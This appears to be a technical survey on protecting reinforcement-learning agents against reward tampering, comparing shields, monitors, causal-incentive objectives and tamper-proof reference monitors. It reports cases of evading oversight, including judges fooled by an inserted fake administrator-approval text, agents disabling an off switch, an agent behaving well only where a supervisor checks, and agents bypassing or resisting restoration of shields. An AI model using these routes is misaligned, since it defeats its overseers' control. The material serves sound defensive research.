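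Pandey and colleagues also gave the scheduling example to nine language models acting as judges, in ten variants with three repetitions each. When the judges screened one action at a time, eight blocked nothing in 30 trials each. The ninth, Kimi-K2.6, blocked an action in three trials, but it also did so in one of 30 harmless trials, so the blocks probably reflected general caution. All nine always blocked an openly forbidden action, forwarding information to an outsider. When the judges could read both runs together, eight flagged the violation in all 30 trials and Llama-4-Maverick flagged it in 17. Pandey and colleagues do not report how often the judges flagged harmless pairs, so the false-alarm rate for this comparison is unknown.

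They also assessed six guardrails from their published designs, without running them. The two strongest, Fides and SAFEFLOW, could cover seven of the eight kinds of violation considered. All six missed the relational kind because none compares runs.

Another of their experiments involved a violation that is visible in a single run. Qwen3-30B worked on a calendar task, and in 22 of 60 runs it disclosed more in total than the user had agreed to, although each disclosure was acceptable by itself. A guard that checked each action against the declared purpose still let this happen in 20 of 60 runs. A guard that kept a running total, which required more memory but not a second run, prevented it in all 60 runs and blocked none of 120 harmless runs.

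### From disclosure to reward

The theorem about single-run monitors applies to any requirement that every run satisfies on its own but some pair of runs violates. The honest and tampering runs in the grid show that the two-run reward formula is such a requirement, so the theorem applies unchanged to reward.

However, designers may want some of the alarms that are false by the theorem's definition. For the scheduling assistant, slots 10 and 11 are both acceptable answers, so a monitor that flagged either one alone would be wrong. In the grid, by contrast, a monitor with a trusted reference function would flag the tampering run at move 19. This is a false alarm by the theorem's definition, because the run alone satisfies the two-run formula, but the designers would want it. The theorem rules out only monitors that use only the two-run formula.

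The version for random agents assumes that the monitor cannot observe the hidden information. When the requirement concerns reward, the hidden information is the state of the reward machinery, which the designers own and can often log. If the log is accurate, a monitor can check that state in the log instead of inferring it from the rewards.

The experimental results carry over less well to reward tampering, because a scheduling assistant usually gains nothing by letting a confidential interview influence its choice, whereas an agent that learns from reward gains by tampering. A low rate of leaks among assistants is therefore weak evidence about how often such an agent would tamper.

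### Checking two copies of the model in advance

If designers have a model that includes the reward machinery, they can check two copies of it side by side before the agent runs, a technique called self-composition. Pandey and colleagues' tool does this for disclosure with a constraint solver. It tries longer and longer pairs of runs until it finds a violation or reaches a limit.

In the grid, a designer could start the search with no rules and find the honest and tampering runs. This pair shows that the rock tile is the cause, so the designer adds the tile formula to the shield and searches again. The next pair might be a run in which the agent visits the user and one in which it does not, with the same rock in the goal area but different rewards. Adding the user formula removes this pair, and no others remain. The result is an ordinary shield that never has to compare runs while the agent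 is working.

Finding one violation takes much less time than listing them all. On a small model with 11 actions, where the violation needed only one run, Pandey and colleagues' tool found the shortest violation in 0.02 to 0.07 seconds for lengths up to 12 steps. Listing every violation took 118 seconds at seven steps. But a search with a length limit can miss longer violations. A limit of 18 moves would miss the grid's honest and tampering runs, because their rewards first differ at move 19. An exhaustive search avoids this problem but must cover every state of the doubled model.

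Neither kind of search can find a way to tamper that the model leaves out.

### Tracking labelled data

Designers without a complete model can use taint tracking to follow where data goes. It labels data from a chosen source and passes the label on to any value that a program computes from that data. To protect reward, the designers would label whatever the agent writes and forbid labelled data from reaching the reward function's code, settings or stored scores, except through the task output that the function should read. This rule is a safety property, so a monitor can enforce it on a single run.

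Like the ban on all writes to the reward machinery, this rule causes false alarms by forbidding harmless changes. It also misses some tampering. Suppose a grading script gives full marks when it cannot find the test file. An agent can get full marks by deleting the file, and the rule misses this because the score is a constant in the script and carries no label. Security researchers call this an implicit flow, because the agent influences which branch the program takes without supplying the data. Pandey and colleagues note that Fides does not prevent implicit flows, as its developers acknowledge.

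A stricter tracker also labels every value that depends on such a branch. Pandey and colleagues say that, for disclosure, this means rejecting nearly everything the agent discloses after it has read unauthorised information. It would be at least as bad for reward, because even an untampered grader branches on the agent's work when it checks whether the tests pass, so every reward would be labelled. The designers would have to decide which influences are part of the task and remove the label from those, and an agent could then tamper through any exception they drew too broadly.

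Some rules also depend on judgements that no label can settle, such as whether an email contains personal data. Ray tested 23 models as judges by having them score 97 ordinary instructions and 35 malicious ones. When calibrated to miss at most 5% of the malicious instructions, every judge blocked everything. With a target of 10%, Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of the malicious instructions and blocked 78% of the ordinary ones. Adding a 16-token text that claimed an administrator's approval raised the miss rate of eight out of 11 judges by 20 to 60 percentage points. An agent that can write to the judge's input could add such a text itself.

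In Ray's tests with a live agent, a strict gate reduced successful attacks from 45 to 4 in 949 runs. It also blocked 78% of the agent's calls, and task completion fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. Blocking also changed what the agent did next. In a separate comparison of 389 paired runs, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate, but 5 succeeded only with it. Ray proves that logs of an agent running without a gate are not enough to predict how well a gate will work, because after a block one agent may stop while another tries a different violation.

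### Comparing runs while the agent is working

A monitor that can store earlier runs or produce new ones can detect relational violations directly. *Monitoring Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes between monitoring a fixed number of runs in parallel and monitoring runs that arrive one after another. In the sequential case, the memory needed depends on the requirement. If all runs must have the same output, the monitor needs to store only one. If runs that agree on p must also agree on q, which is the form reward integrity takes, the monitor must remember the values of q for every p it has encountered.

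For the grid, the monitor's memory could be a table with an entry for each combination of time step and arrangement of the objects, with at most 6,072 arrangements. The monitor fills in an entry the first time a run reaches it and raises an alarm if a later run earns a different reward there. The completed table would be a reference function, but its values would come from whichever run reached each entry first. If the tampering run comes first, the monitor records 2 points for a diamond and a rock in the goal area, and the honest run sets off the alarm. The alarm therefore doesn't identify which run earned the wrong reward.

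*Runtime Enforcement of Hyperproperties* (Coenen, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2022) describes programs that correct a system's outputs instead of only raising an alarm. For parallel runs, the method treats all the runs as one trace, rewrites the requirement as an ordinary temporal formula about that trace, and solves a game, much as Alshiekh and colleagues do for a single run. The program intervenes only when the system's next output would leave no way to guarantee the requirement. Nearly all the computation happens before the runs start and takes time triply exponential in the number of runs.

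One experiment required a protocol for sharing a resource to treat two processes alike. Preparing the game took 313 seconds for two runs, but did not finish within two hours for more than two. Once the game was ready, processing 10,000 steps took about 0.15 seconds, including corrections. In a simpler experiment, which required equal inputs to produce equal outputs, preparation took 0.5 seconds for three runs and 66 seconds for eight.

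Sequential runs are harder because the program cannot change a run that has already finished. Coenen and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide in general whether a requirement is enforceable in this setting. They can handle a simpler version in which the program corrects only the current run, with no guarantee that the next one can comply. Applied to rewards, such a program could make matters worse, because if the tampering run came first, the program would have to give every later honest run 2 points for the same objects.

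In a large environment, two runs may never reach the same task state at the same step, so the monitor has nothing to compare. In *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces*, Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa (2025) solve this by having the monitor construct the second run. In their experiment, a robot crossed a 10-by-10 grid through a given list of areas, and the monitor had to detect whether the robot's visible path depended on a secret destination. With constructed runs, the monitor typically found a violation after observing one or two real runs. Without them, it could need hundreds of real runs, and it found no violations when the list had more than nine areas.

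Secure multi-execution, an established version of this method, runs a second copy of a program with default values in place of its secrets and compares the public outputs. For checking a reward, the second copy would be the reward machinery as the designers installed it, which would score the same task outcome again. This copy can serve as the trusted reference if the agent cannot reach it, which is also why a grader is isolated from the agent it grades. The copy does not help if it receives the same false information as the original, such as a camera image with a fake diamond in it.

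The comparison also has to use the right features. Pandey and colleagues audited Claude Sonnet 4.6 over 80 scheduling episodes and, after correcting an error in their analysis, found no leaks, which puts the leak rate at no more than 3.7% with 95% confidence. The initial analysis had found a statistically significant leak because the analysis program picked up a difference in wording, even though the model had offered identical slots in both conditions. An audit of rewards could go wrong in the same way if it recorded the task state too finely or too coarsely.

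### Training against the requirement

*HYPRL* (Hsu, Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour, 2025) trains agents to satisfy a hyperproperty instead of enforcing it. The reward is a number called robustness, computed from the hyperproperty's formula, that measures how close a group of runs is to satisfying it. For the requirement that two agents never collide, for example, robustness depends on the smallest distance between them. A standard learning algorithm then trains one policy for each run in the formula, without needing the environment's transition probabilities.

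Hsu and colleagues compared HYPRL with a shield on four maps where two agents had to reach their goals without colliding. On the Pentagon map, the agents trained with HYPRL averaged 11.9 steps and 0.53 collisions, while the shielded agents averaged 75.2 steps and had no collisions. On the ISR map, the HYPRL agents averaged 7.6 steps and 0.25 collisions, while the shielded agents averaged 17.4 steps and again had no collisions. Neither method led to collisions on the other two maps.

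This approach is unsuitable for protecting reward integrity. The robustness value is a reward, so an agent that can tamper with its reward can also tamper with the signal that should discourage tampering. The two policies can also satisfy the formula without making reward any more reliable. For example, if one policy moves only the diamond and the other only rocks, their task states never match after the first push, so the formula does not restrict their rewards. The method also requires a fully observable environment.

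### Choosing a method

The choice of method depends on what the designers can observe and run. Methods nearer the top of this table generally give stronger protection, so a designer can start with the first row that applies.

| What the designers have | Method | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| A trusted reference function, or a copy of the reward machinery that the agent cannot reach | Check every reward against it | Both give the same wrong reward, with no alarm |
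| A model that includes the reward machinery | Check two copies, then build a shield | The agent tampers in a way that the model omits, with no alarm |
| A view of how data reaches the reward function | Taint tracking | The monitor blocks honest work, or misses an implicit flow |
| Stored runs, or the ability to run the agent again | Compare runs | No two runs are comparable, or an alarm does not show which run is wrong |
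| Control over training only | Train against the formula | Tampering continues at an unknown rate, with no alarm |
| One run at a time and none of the above | A single-run monitor that accepts false alarms | The monitor blocks compliant runs, and becomes blind to relational violations if its designers remove every false alarm |

A designer can use some of these methods to check each other. For example, a designer who has verified a model can also store real runs and compare them. If two runs have the same task state but different rewards, and the model rules this out, either the model is wrong or something has bypassed the shield.

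## Choosing between blocking actions and changing the objective

Shields and monitors stop or detect tampering by an agent that would gain from it. Designers can also change the agent's objective so that it gains nothing from tampering.

### What a causal influence diagram can rule out

Designers can use a causal influence diagram to check whether a new objective removes the motive to tamper. The diagram has a node for each variable at each time step. Square nodes are the agent's decisions, diamond nodes are its utilities (the quantities whose expected sum it maximises), and round nodes are everything else. A solid arrow from X to Y means X may directly affect Y. A dotted arrow from X to a decision, called an information link, means the agent knows X when it makes that decision. The agent's policy for a decision can depend only on variables linked to it in this way.

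In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, the action A₁ can affect the next reward R₂ through the positions of the objects (A₁ → S₂ → R₂) or through the reward parameters (A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂).

Everitt and colleagues define an instrumental goal as an event the agent can cause that would increase its observed reward. Influencing a variable can be an instrumental goal only if the variable lies on a directed path from a decision to a utility. Since Θ₂ lies on such a path, an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent may have an instrumental goal to tamper with its reward function.

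Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, make this precise for a single decision D. Let U be the total utility, and let X_d be the value X would have if the decision were d. Then U_{X_d} is the utility if X changed to that value while the actual decision determined everything else. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy,

E[U_{X_d}] ≠ E[U]

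for some alternative decision d, given what the agent knows.

It is easy to prove that an incentive requires a path. If no path leads from D to X, changing the decision does not change X. If no path leads from X to U, changing X does not change the utility. In both cases, the two expectations are equal.

A diagram can prove that an incentive is absent but not that one is present. If there is a path, some model with that diagram contains the incentive, but the designer's own model may not, because an arrow means only that one variable may depend on another. For example, a reward function that always gives the maximum reward has the same diagram as any other, yet the agent gains nothing by changing it.

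The path must start at a decision because an agent cannot pursue what it cannot affect. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois et al., 2020) points out that an older definition lacked this requirement. Under that definition, a chess program always had an incentive for its opponent to resign immediately, even if it could not make that happen.

When every path from a variable to the utilities passes through the agent's own later decisions, the agent's only reason to influence that variable is to make it more informative. Several of the results below leave this motive in place.

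### Optimising the current reward function

An ordinary agent at step k tries to maximise the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₜ) over future steps t, so it gains if it can raise later rewards by changing Θₜ. Everitt and colleagues credit Jürgen Schmidhuber with an alternative, in which the agent scores all the future states it predicts with the reward function it has now:

Σₜ R(Sₜ; Θₖ)

Later reward functions do not appear in this sum, but they still determine the agent's later actions, because at each step it optimises the function it has at that time. For example, it might bring rocks into the goal area and remove them again after a correction. The agent can either plan for such changes or ignore them.

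Everitt and colleagues analyse both kinds of agent under three assumptions about the reward function:

- **Private.** The reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. This fails if, for example, the agent could change its reward function to convince others that it will cooperate.
- **Uninformative.** The reward function provides no information about how the world will respond to the agent's actions. This fails if the user's reaction to a change would reveal something useful.
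- **State-based.** The reward function scores states of the world, not which reward function the agent has at the time.

If all three hold, an agent that plans for later changes to its reward function can have no instrumental goal for that function except to preserve it. In the grid, this agent gathers rocks and avoids both the tiles and the user. An ordinary agent does the same under a shield that forbids any change to the parameters.

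An agent that ignores later changes to its reward function chooses each action as if it would always keep optimising the current one. If the reward function is private and state-based, this agent has no instrumental goal to influence it. In the grid, it gathers diamonds and neither avoids the user nor seeks out the tiles.

It does so partly because of the grid's layout. The agent at first intends to gather rocks, and the shortest route to them crosses the user's cell, so the agent is corrected after one move. If the user stood a few cells off that route, the agent would have no reason to avoid or visit the user, and it would gather rocks.

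The better kind depends on whether the designers worry more about accidental changes to the reward function or about being unable to correct it. Ignoring changes also simplifies the algorithm, since the agent doesn't have to predict its own later reward functions.

### Learning the reward without steering it

An agent can also treat corrections as evidence about what its users want. This gives it a reason to seek corrections, but it may also try to steer them.

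*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. The parent's answer determines the child's reward function, and rewards are easier to get in banking. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose its reward function by choosing whom to ask.

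They call a learning process uninfluenceable if the agent's history matters only as evidence about the environment. Formally, there must be a rule that gives the probability of each reward function R in each environment μ, such that after any complete history h

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h)

The child's process meets this condition if the parents are certain to agree, because asking either one then reveals the same fact.

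A weaker condition, unriggability, requires only that the agent's policy does not affect the reward function it ends up with on average, which still allows manipulation. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is supposed to win with the colour it gets. Before the toss, it can swap the two reward functions, so that it will earn its reward by losing. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable, but the agent will swap them because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

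Armstrong and colleagues tested the parents example on a small grid, where money was worth 10 to a banker, a stethoscope was worth 1 to a doctor, and each move reduced the reward by 0.1. They defined the correct reward function as the one the mother would name. In one test, both parents would have said "doctor". The ordinary agent learned not to ask them, which left its reward function an even mixture of banker and doctor, and took the money. Its reward was 4.9 under that mixture but −0.1 under the correct function. It avoided its parents for the same reason that a tampering agent in the rocks-and-diamonds grid avoids the user.

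An agent that optimised what the mother *would* say went straight to the stethoscope and earned 0.9. This agent used counterfactual reward, which can make any learning process uninfluenceable. The designers choose a fixed safe policy, and the agent optimises the reward function that would have resulted if it had followed that policy. Armstrong and colleagues compare this to telling an agent to maximise the reward function that people would have written in an envelope if they had never switched it on. The agent can still put its own message in the envelope, but this does not change what the people would have written.

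Everitt and colleagues prove that if the reward function is private, uninformative and state-based, a counterfactual-reward agent's only possible instrumental goal concerning the actual reward function is to make it more informative about the counterfactual one. In the grid, the safe policy could be to go to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user makes corrections can predict that this policy would lead to a reward for diamonds, so it gathers diamonds.

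They also analyse direct learning, in which the agent tries to maximise the intended reward itself and uses data from the user to estimate it. The assumptions are similar: the data must not affect the world directly, provide information about how the world responds to actions, or enter the reward. The agent's only possible instrumental goal for the data is then to make it more informative about the intended reward. In the grid, an agent that knows the user is trustworthy visits them as soon as possible. If there were also an unreliable source of corrections, the agent would ignore it.

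However, the agent never observes the intended reward, so it cannot learn from experience how the user's data relates to it. The designers must specify that relationship, and if they get it wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction. A counterfactual-reward agent avoids this problem if it can learn how users make corrections, but it may ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under the safe policy. Both agents can still gain from information, so they might, for example, interrogate the user by force.

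Armstrong and colleagues add that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while the agent is running, so designers have to decide a great deal in advance. Everitt and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the agent learns by an uninfluenceable process but ignores possible changes to the process itself. If the learning goes wrong, the user can replace the process, and the agent has no incentive to resist.

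### Cutting selected paths

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) treats several of these proposals as cases of one method, in which designers divide the state into an ordinary part S and a delicate part Z. Part of the state is delicate if designers would struggle to say what its value should be and an agent could easily do harm by deliberately influencing it. Examples include a user's political beliefs and the program that computes reward.

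The agent then scores each action a by the return it would earn if Z developed as it would have under some default action. This score includes the action's effects through S but not through Z, which removes any path from the decision through Z to the objective. If Z is the reward function, fixing Z at its present value gives current-reward optimisation, and letting Z develop under a safe policy gives counterfactual reward.

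In a test by Farquhar and colleagues, an agent could take a long path for a reward of 1 or a short path for a reward of 10, but a person was blocking the short path. An ordinary agent pushed the person into the river and took the short path. An agent whose objective treated the person's position as fixed took the long path. When the researchers made this second agent act at random 10% of the time, it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then took the short path, which was now clear.

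The method makes an agent safe only if Z is also stable, meaning that the agent is unlikely to damage it by accident. Farquhar and colleagues think this may be a reasonable assumption for a reward function that designers can isolate. In their simulated recommender system, users' preferences were not stable, because users became more interested in whatever they saw. The new objective reduced the drift in preferences without much loss of accuracy, but even random recommendations caused some drift. For effects that take more than one step, designers also need a simulator or further assumptions, because experiments alone cannot determine how much of an action's effect passes through Z.

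Cutting a path from the objective also removes useful influence along that path. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, compared a path-specific objective with a kind of shield in two small games. In one game, a signaller knew a number between 0 and 2, and another player had to guess it from the signal. The signaller usually gained from a correct guess, but in one round in ten it gained more by misleading the other player. The path-specific objective ignored the signal's effect on the guess, so the signaller had no reason to send a meaningful signal and learned nothing. With the shield, which rejected only deceptive policies, the signaller learned the best honest policy. In the other game, both methods led to the best honest policy.

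These games had only one step, and the shield checked whole policies during training by trying every possible situation, which would be impractical in a large environment. But the same problem can arise with reward, because an objective that excludes all of the agent's influence on its reward function also excludes the benefit of visiting the user.

### Removing the motive to deceive the reward function's sensors

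None of these objectives prevents input tampering by itself, because a reward function that the agent has not altered can still receive false observations. Everitt and colleagues analyse two remedies.

One way to change the objective is to compute reward from the whole history of actions and observations. If some deterministic policy reliably does the task, some history-based reward function rewards the agent only while it follows that policy. In the fake-diamond grid, this function would reward an agent that takes one step up, then moves right and stops. This proves that a solution exists, but designers who knew the right policy could program it directly. The approach also does not prevent reward function tampering, since the original function cannot penalise the agent after the agent has replaced it.

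The other remedy, which Everitt and colleagues attribute to Bill Hibbard, is to compute reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of from its latest observation. To plan well, an agent needs a model that predicts future observations. In the fake-diamond grid, adding a fifth fake clears the lens, so a good model must track where the real diamonds are. The reward function can then use the model's count of real diamonds, and the agent gains nothing by covering its camera.

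The agent might tamper with the model instead. Everitt and colleagues show that an agent that plans for changes to its model may have an instrumental goal to preserve it. An agent that ignores such changes has no instrumental goal to influence the model, provided that the reward function is fixed and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions. The reward function must still interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. If it misinterprets some of them, the agent can earn reward by entering those belief states.

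### Motives that remain and actions that remain

A shield blocks an action without removing the agent's incentive to take it. Whether the agent learns to work around the shield depends on the learning algorithm.

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, studied agents whose chosen actions may be changed before execution, as happens under a shield that overwrites actions. They proved that Q-learning converges to the policy that would be best if nothing overrode the agent. It therefore keeps proposing forbidden actions but has no incentive to avoid or disable the override. One version of Sarsa, a related algorithm that learns from the actions the agent takes next, accounts for future overrides and so may steer towards situations where they are less restrictive. Evolution strategies, which search for policies with a high total reward, can also learn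 policies that get past the override.

In a test where a supervisor might interrupt the agent unless it first disabled an off switch, Q-learning left the switch alone, while one version of Sarsa and the evolution strategy disabled it. In a separate test, the evolution strategy learned to behave well where the supervisor was checking and to exploit a flaw in the reward elsewhere.

Q-learning ignores overrides only if it assigns each reward to the executed action, as *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends. If it assigns the reward to the proposed action, the shield becomes part of the environment the agent learns about, and the agent may learn to avoid the shield. The proof also assumes that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. A shield that always blocks an action prevents this, so a simple Q-learning agent may never discover how much reward tampering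 would bring. An agent that plans with an accurate model of its environment could predict that reward without trying the action.

Changing the objective has the opposite weakness, because the action remains available and the agent can take it by accident. Suppose an agent optimises its current reward function and ignores later changes. After visiting the user, it steps onto the rock tile while exploring at random, which alters its reward function. It now optimises the altered function, so it brings in both rocks along with the diamond, for an intended reward of −1 per step. Although it had no motive to cause the change, it also has no motive to reverse it. A counterfactual-reward agent would recover, because the accident does not alter what would have happened under the safe policy.

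The results about objectives also assume that the agent optimises the objective it is given. Everitt and colleagues set aside the possibility that training produces a model with a different goal. Alshiekh and colleagues' correctness theorem does not require this assumption.

### Comparing the two methods on the grid

The table compares the shield built from the tile and user formulas with an agent that optimises its current reward function and ignores later changes.

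| | Shield | Changed objective |
|---|---|---|
| What the designers provide | labels, formulas, and every transition that might occur | the reward function's place in a causal diagram, and an algorithm that optimises the new objective |
| Conclusion | no run breaks the formulas | the agent gains nothing by changing its reward function |
| Time | runs of any length, with an automaton to record the relevant history | a fixed number of steps, with a copy of each variable for every step |
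| Probability | not needed, unless the designers accept some risk | not needed to check for paths, but needed to compute a policy |
| Counterfactuals | not expressible in a formula about one run | built into the definition of an incentive |
| Typical failure | a missing transition lets the agent tamper | a missing arrow hides a motive, or the agent tampers by accident |

The two methods are vulnerable to different design mistakes. Suppose the designers overlooked that pushing a rock onto the rock tile also flips the parameter. The shield allows the push, and an ordinary agent can use it to gain reward. The changed objective still works because it removes the motive to tamper with the parameters by any route, so the designers have to identify the reward function but not every way of altering it.

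Suppose instead that a gate on a shortcut opens whenever the rock parameter is +1. The reward function is then not private, because it affects the world directly. If the designers leave out the arrow for this effect, they will wrongly conclude that the agent has no motive to flip the parameter. The shield still blocks the tile, whatever the agent's reason for stepping on it.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues also note that the diagrams do not show how strong an incentive is and do not easily represent causal relationships that change over time. An automaton can more easily represent a rule such as "not until the agent has visited the user".

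### Two copies of the world

Everitt and colleagues draw the counterfactual-reward agent as a twin network, a diagram with two copies of most variables. One copy contains what happens when the agent acts, and the other contains what would have happened under the safe policy. The agent's reward combines them:

R(Sₜ; Θ̃ₜ)

Here Sₜ is the actual state and Θ̃ₜ is the reward function from the safe copy.

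Like the twin network, the two-run formula compares two versions of events. It requires equal rewards for equal task states across every pair of runs the system can produce, whereas the twin network always compares the actual run with one under the safe policy. The formula is a requirement that a system either meets or fails, while the twin network defines a quantity for the agent to maximise.

A reward computed exactly in this way satisfies the formula for any two runs with the same random draws:

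1. The safe policy is fixed, so the agent's actual actions cannot affect Θ̃ₜ.
2. The two runs therefore have the same Θ̃ₜ at each step.
3. If they also have the same task state at that step, they have the same reward.

The honest and tampering runs from the grid both ended with a diamond and a rock in the goal area. Under the safe policy, the user would have corrected the parameters at the start, so both runs earn 1 − 1 = 0, even though the tampering agent has flipped the rock parameter.

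The safe copy in effect provides the trusted reference function that a shield or monitor would need. But in practice the agent has to estimate Θ̃ₜ from its observations. Two runs with different observations may produce different estimates, and the formula can then fail. The reward function from the safe copy may also be consistent but wrong.

### Logics for causes and time

A few researchers have combined temporal logic with causal models. Kazemi and Paoletti (2022), in *Causal Temporal Reasoning for Markov Decision Processes*, introduced a probabilistic temporal logic with a counterfactual operator. A formula can refer to the probability that a temporal property would have held in a past run if the agent had followed a different policy. In the grid, a designer could use it to check whether the rock parameter would now be −1 if the agent had gone to the user and stayed there. If so, and the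 actual parameter is +1, the agent's behaviour caused the difference.

*Temporal Causal Reasoning with (Non-Recursive) Structural Equation Models* (2025) combines linear temporal logic with causal models that may contain loops, which causal influence diagrams do not allow. *A Non-Interventionist Approach to Causal Reasoning based on Lewisian Counterfactuals* (2025) develops a logic in which a program can check claims about causes, and proposes adding temporal operators to it.

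Gladyshev, Alechina and Logan (2026) prove in *Temporal Causal Models as a Model of Computation* that such models can represent any computation if they have infinitely many variables. No algorithm can therefore answer every question about what such a model will eventually do, so a designer who wants automatic checks would need to restrict the model, as shields already do with finite abstractions.

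These logics could help designers state which influences on a reward are improper. To enforce such a statement with a shield, designers would still need an algorithm that chooses safe actions before the outcome is known.

### When to use both

A shield is better when the designers can list the tampering actions and the task does not need them. Changing the objective is better when the same action can serve the task or tamper with the reward, as with a recommendation that may inform a user or manipulate them. It is also better when the designers can identify the reward function but not every way the agent could tamper with it.

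An objective that treats people's preferences as fixed may be unsuitable if those preferences change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) models people whose reward functions change and can be influenced by an AI system, and shows that existing alignment methods may reward questionable influence in that setting. Designers then have to decide which changes in people are acceptable before they can write a formula or an objective.

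Using both methods protects against more mistakes, but only if they are compatible. The table gives the intended reward per step that each kind of agent eventually earns in the grid, assuming it finds its best policy and makes no accidental moves.

| What the agent optimises | No shield | Tile and user formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Observed reward | −1 | 1 |
| Current reward function, planning for later changes | −2 | 0 |
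| Current reward function, ignoring later changes | 1 | 1 |
| Intended reward, learned directly | 1 | 1 |
| Counterfactual reward | 1 | 1 |

The agent that plans for later changes does nothing useful under the shield. It starts out valuing rocks, and the shield keeps the goal area empty until the agent visits the user. The agent can predict that a visit would make it deliver the diamond, which is worth −1 under its current reward function, so it prefers to stay away and get 0.

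The agent that ignores later changes works well with the same shield. It would go out of its way to visit the user so that it could start delivering rocks, and the visit would correct it. The tile formula then prevents the accidental step that could undo the correction. If the designers have overlooked another way to change the parameters, the agent has no incentive to look for it.

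## Protecting a shield that the agent can reach

Pairing a shield with a changed objective helps only while the shield runs as its designers built it. Alshiekh and colleagues draw a boundary between the agent and the shield, which lets them treat safety and learning as separate problems, and their proofs also rely on it. In the proofs, the shield is a finite machine with a fixed table of allowed actions. The agent's actions can move the machine from one state to another but can't rewrite the table, because the table is not part of the environment. On a real computer, the table is stored in a file that the agent may be able to overwrite.

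In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) explain the difference with two imaginary agents. Alexei plays a video game. He sees only the screen, acts only through the controller, and nothing in the game can touch his brain. Emmy is part of the world she acts on. She has no well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than her environment, can reason about and change herself, and is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her. Alshiekh and colleagues' agent is in Alexei's position, but an agent that shares a computer with its shield is in Emmy's.

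Some formal models drop the boundary between agent and environment. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) defines intelligence for an agent that its environment computes and can modify. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) notes that a physical agent with versatile actuators can usually find some way to damage its internals or reprogram itself, and becomes more likely to find one as its general intelligence increases. The paper proves that designers could build an agent that is able to modify itself but refrains, but a shield also has to work for agents that would modify themselves.

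Preventing the first breach matters more than repairing it. Ring and Orseau extend their delusion-box model by letting the environment rewrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, they argue, the best reinforcement-learning agent then behaves exactly like an agent whose only task is to keep its own code unchanged. The agent already gives itself full reward, so it can lose reward only if something changes its code. An agent that has bypassed its shield may therefore have a reason to resist anyone who tries to restore control.

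### Three requirements from computer security

The US Air Force had a similar problem in the early 1970s. It wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and some of those people might be malicious. Such a user had legitimate access and could run any program on the machine that was supposed to enforce the rules. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, recommended building systems around a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what its user may do. The mechanism that does the checking has to meet three requirements:

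- Nobody can tamper with it.
- The system always invokes it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Anderson applied these requirements to a computer of the time, the HIS 635, and its operating system, GCOS III. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but it suspended this check while the operating system was doing work for the user, so the system did not always invoke the mechanism. Even if the operating system itself counted as the mechanism, its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to analyse completely, and attackers had already broken into it several times.

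The ban on tampering has to cover the shield's stored state as well as its code. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, the shield stores one bit that records whether the agent has visited the user. An agent that flips this bit can deliver rocks at once, even though the shield's program and table are unchanged. The ban must also cover the shield's configuration, its clock and the code that produces its labels.

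Meeting the second requirement depends on what happens when the shield fails. If actions go through whenever the shield crashes or takes too long, the agent can get any action through by crashing the shield first. Blocking every action after a crash works in the grid, where standing still is harmless, but in the water tank, a valve that was open when the shield crashed would stay open and the tank would overflow. The tank therefore needs a fallback controller. By Anderson's reasoning, any program that runs while the monitor is suspended is part of the security apparatus, so the fallback has to meet the same requirements as the shield.

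Shields do better on size, because a short program can check the output of the program that solves the safety game. The solver may be long and complicated, but nobody has to trust it. Given a proposed winning region W, the checker only has to confirm the conditions that the correctness theorem depends on: W contains the starting state and no unsafe state, from every state in W some action leads back into W whatever label comes next, and the shield allows only such actions. For the tank, the checker has to go through at most 602 states.

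The shield's table is small, but it depends on the large system that runs it. Anderson wanted builders either to certify their compilers as free of hidden "trap doors" or to verify the compilers' output independently. The reference monitor also depends on working hardware, physical security and reliable identification of users. If a neural network produces the shield's labels from camera images, the network is also part of the mechanism, and it is much harder to verify than the table.

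Testing a system by attacking it is a poor substitute for verification. The Air Force's "tiger teams" had broken into every system they were known to have tried, but Anderson pointed out that a failed attack would still have left the system's security unknown.

### A shield that guards itself

A designer might try to get tamper-proofing from the shield's own specification. Let "altered" be true when the shield's code, table or memory differs from what the designers installed or the shield's own program wrote. The formula is

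G(¬altered)

A shield checks each action against this formula before the action happens. Checking only afterwards would be of little use, because an altered shield might no longer perform the check. If stepping on cell C5 of the grid switches the shield off, a shield with this formula blocks three more moves: right from B5, down from C4 and left from D5. The honest route to the diamond doesn't use C5, so the agent loses nothing.

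The general argument is an induction over time. It needs three assumptions:

- The shield is intact at the start, in a state from which it can remain so.
- Only actions that pass through the shield can alter it.
- The model predicts every alteration that an action can cause.

The proof is short:

1. Suppose that the shield is altered at some step, and let n be the first such step.
2. The shield was intact just before step n, so it judged the agent's action by its original table.
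3. That action caused the alteration, and the model predicted it.
4. The original table excludes every action that could lead to "altered", so the shield blocked the action. This contradicts step 3, so there is no first alteration and therefore no alteration at all.

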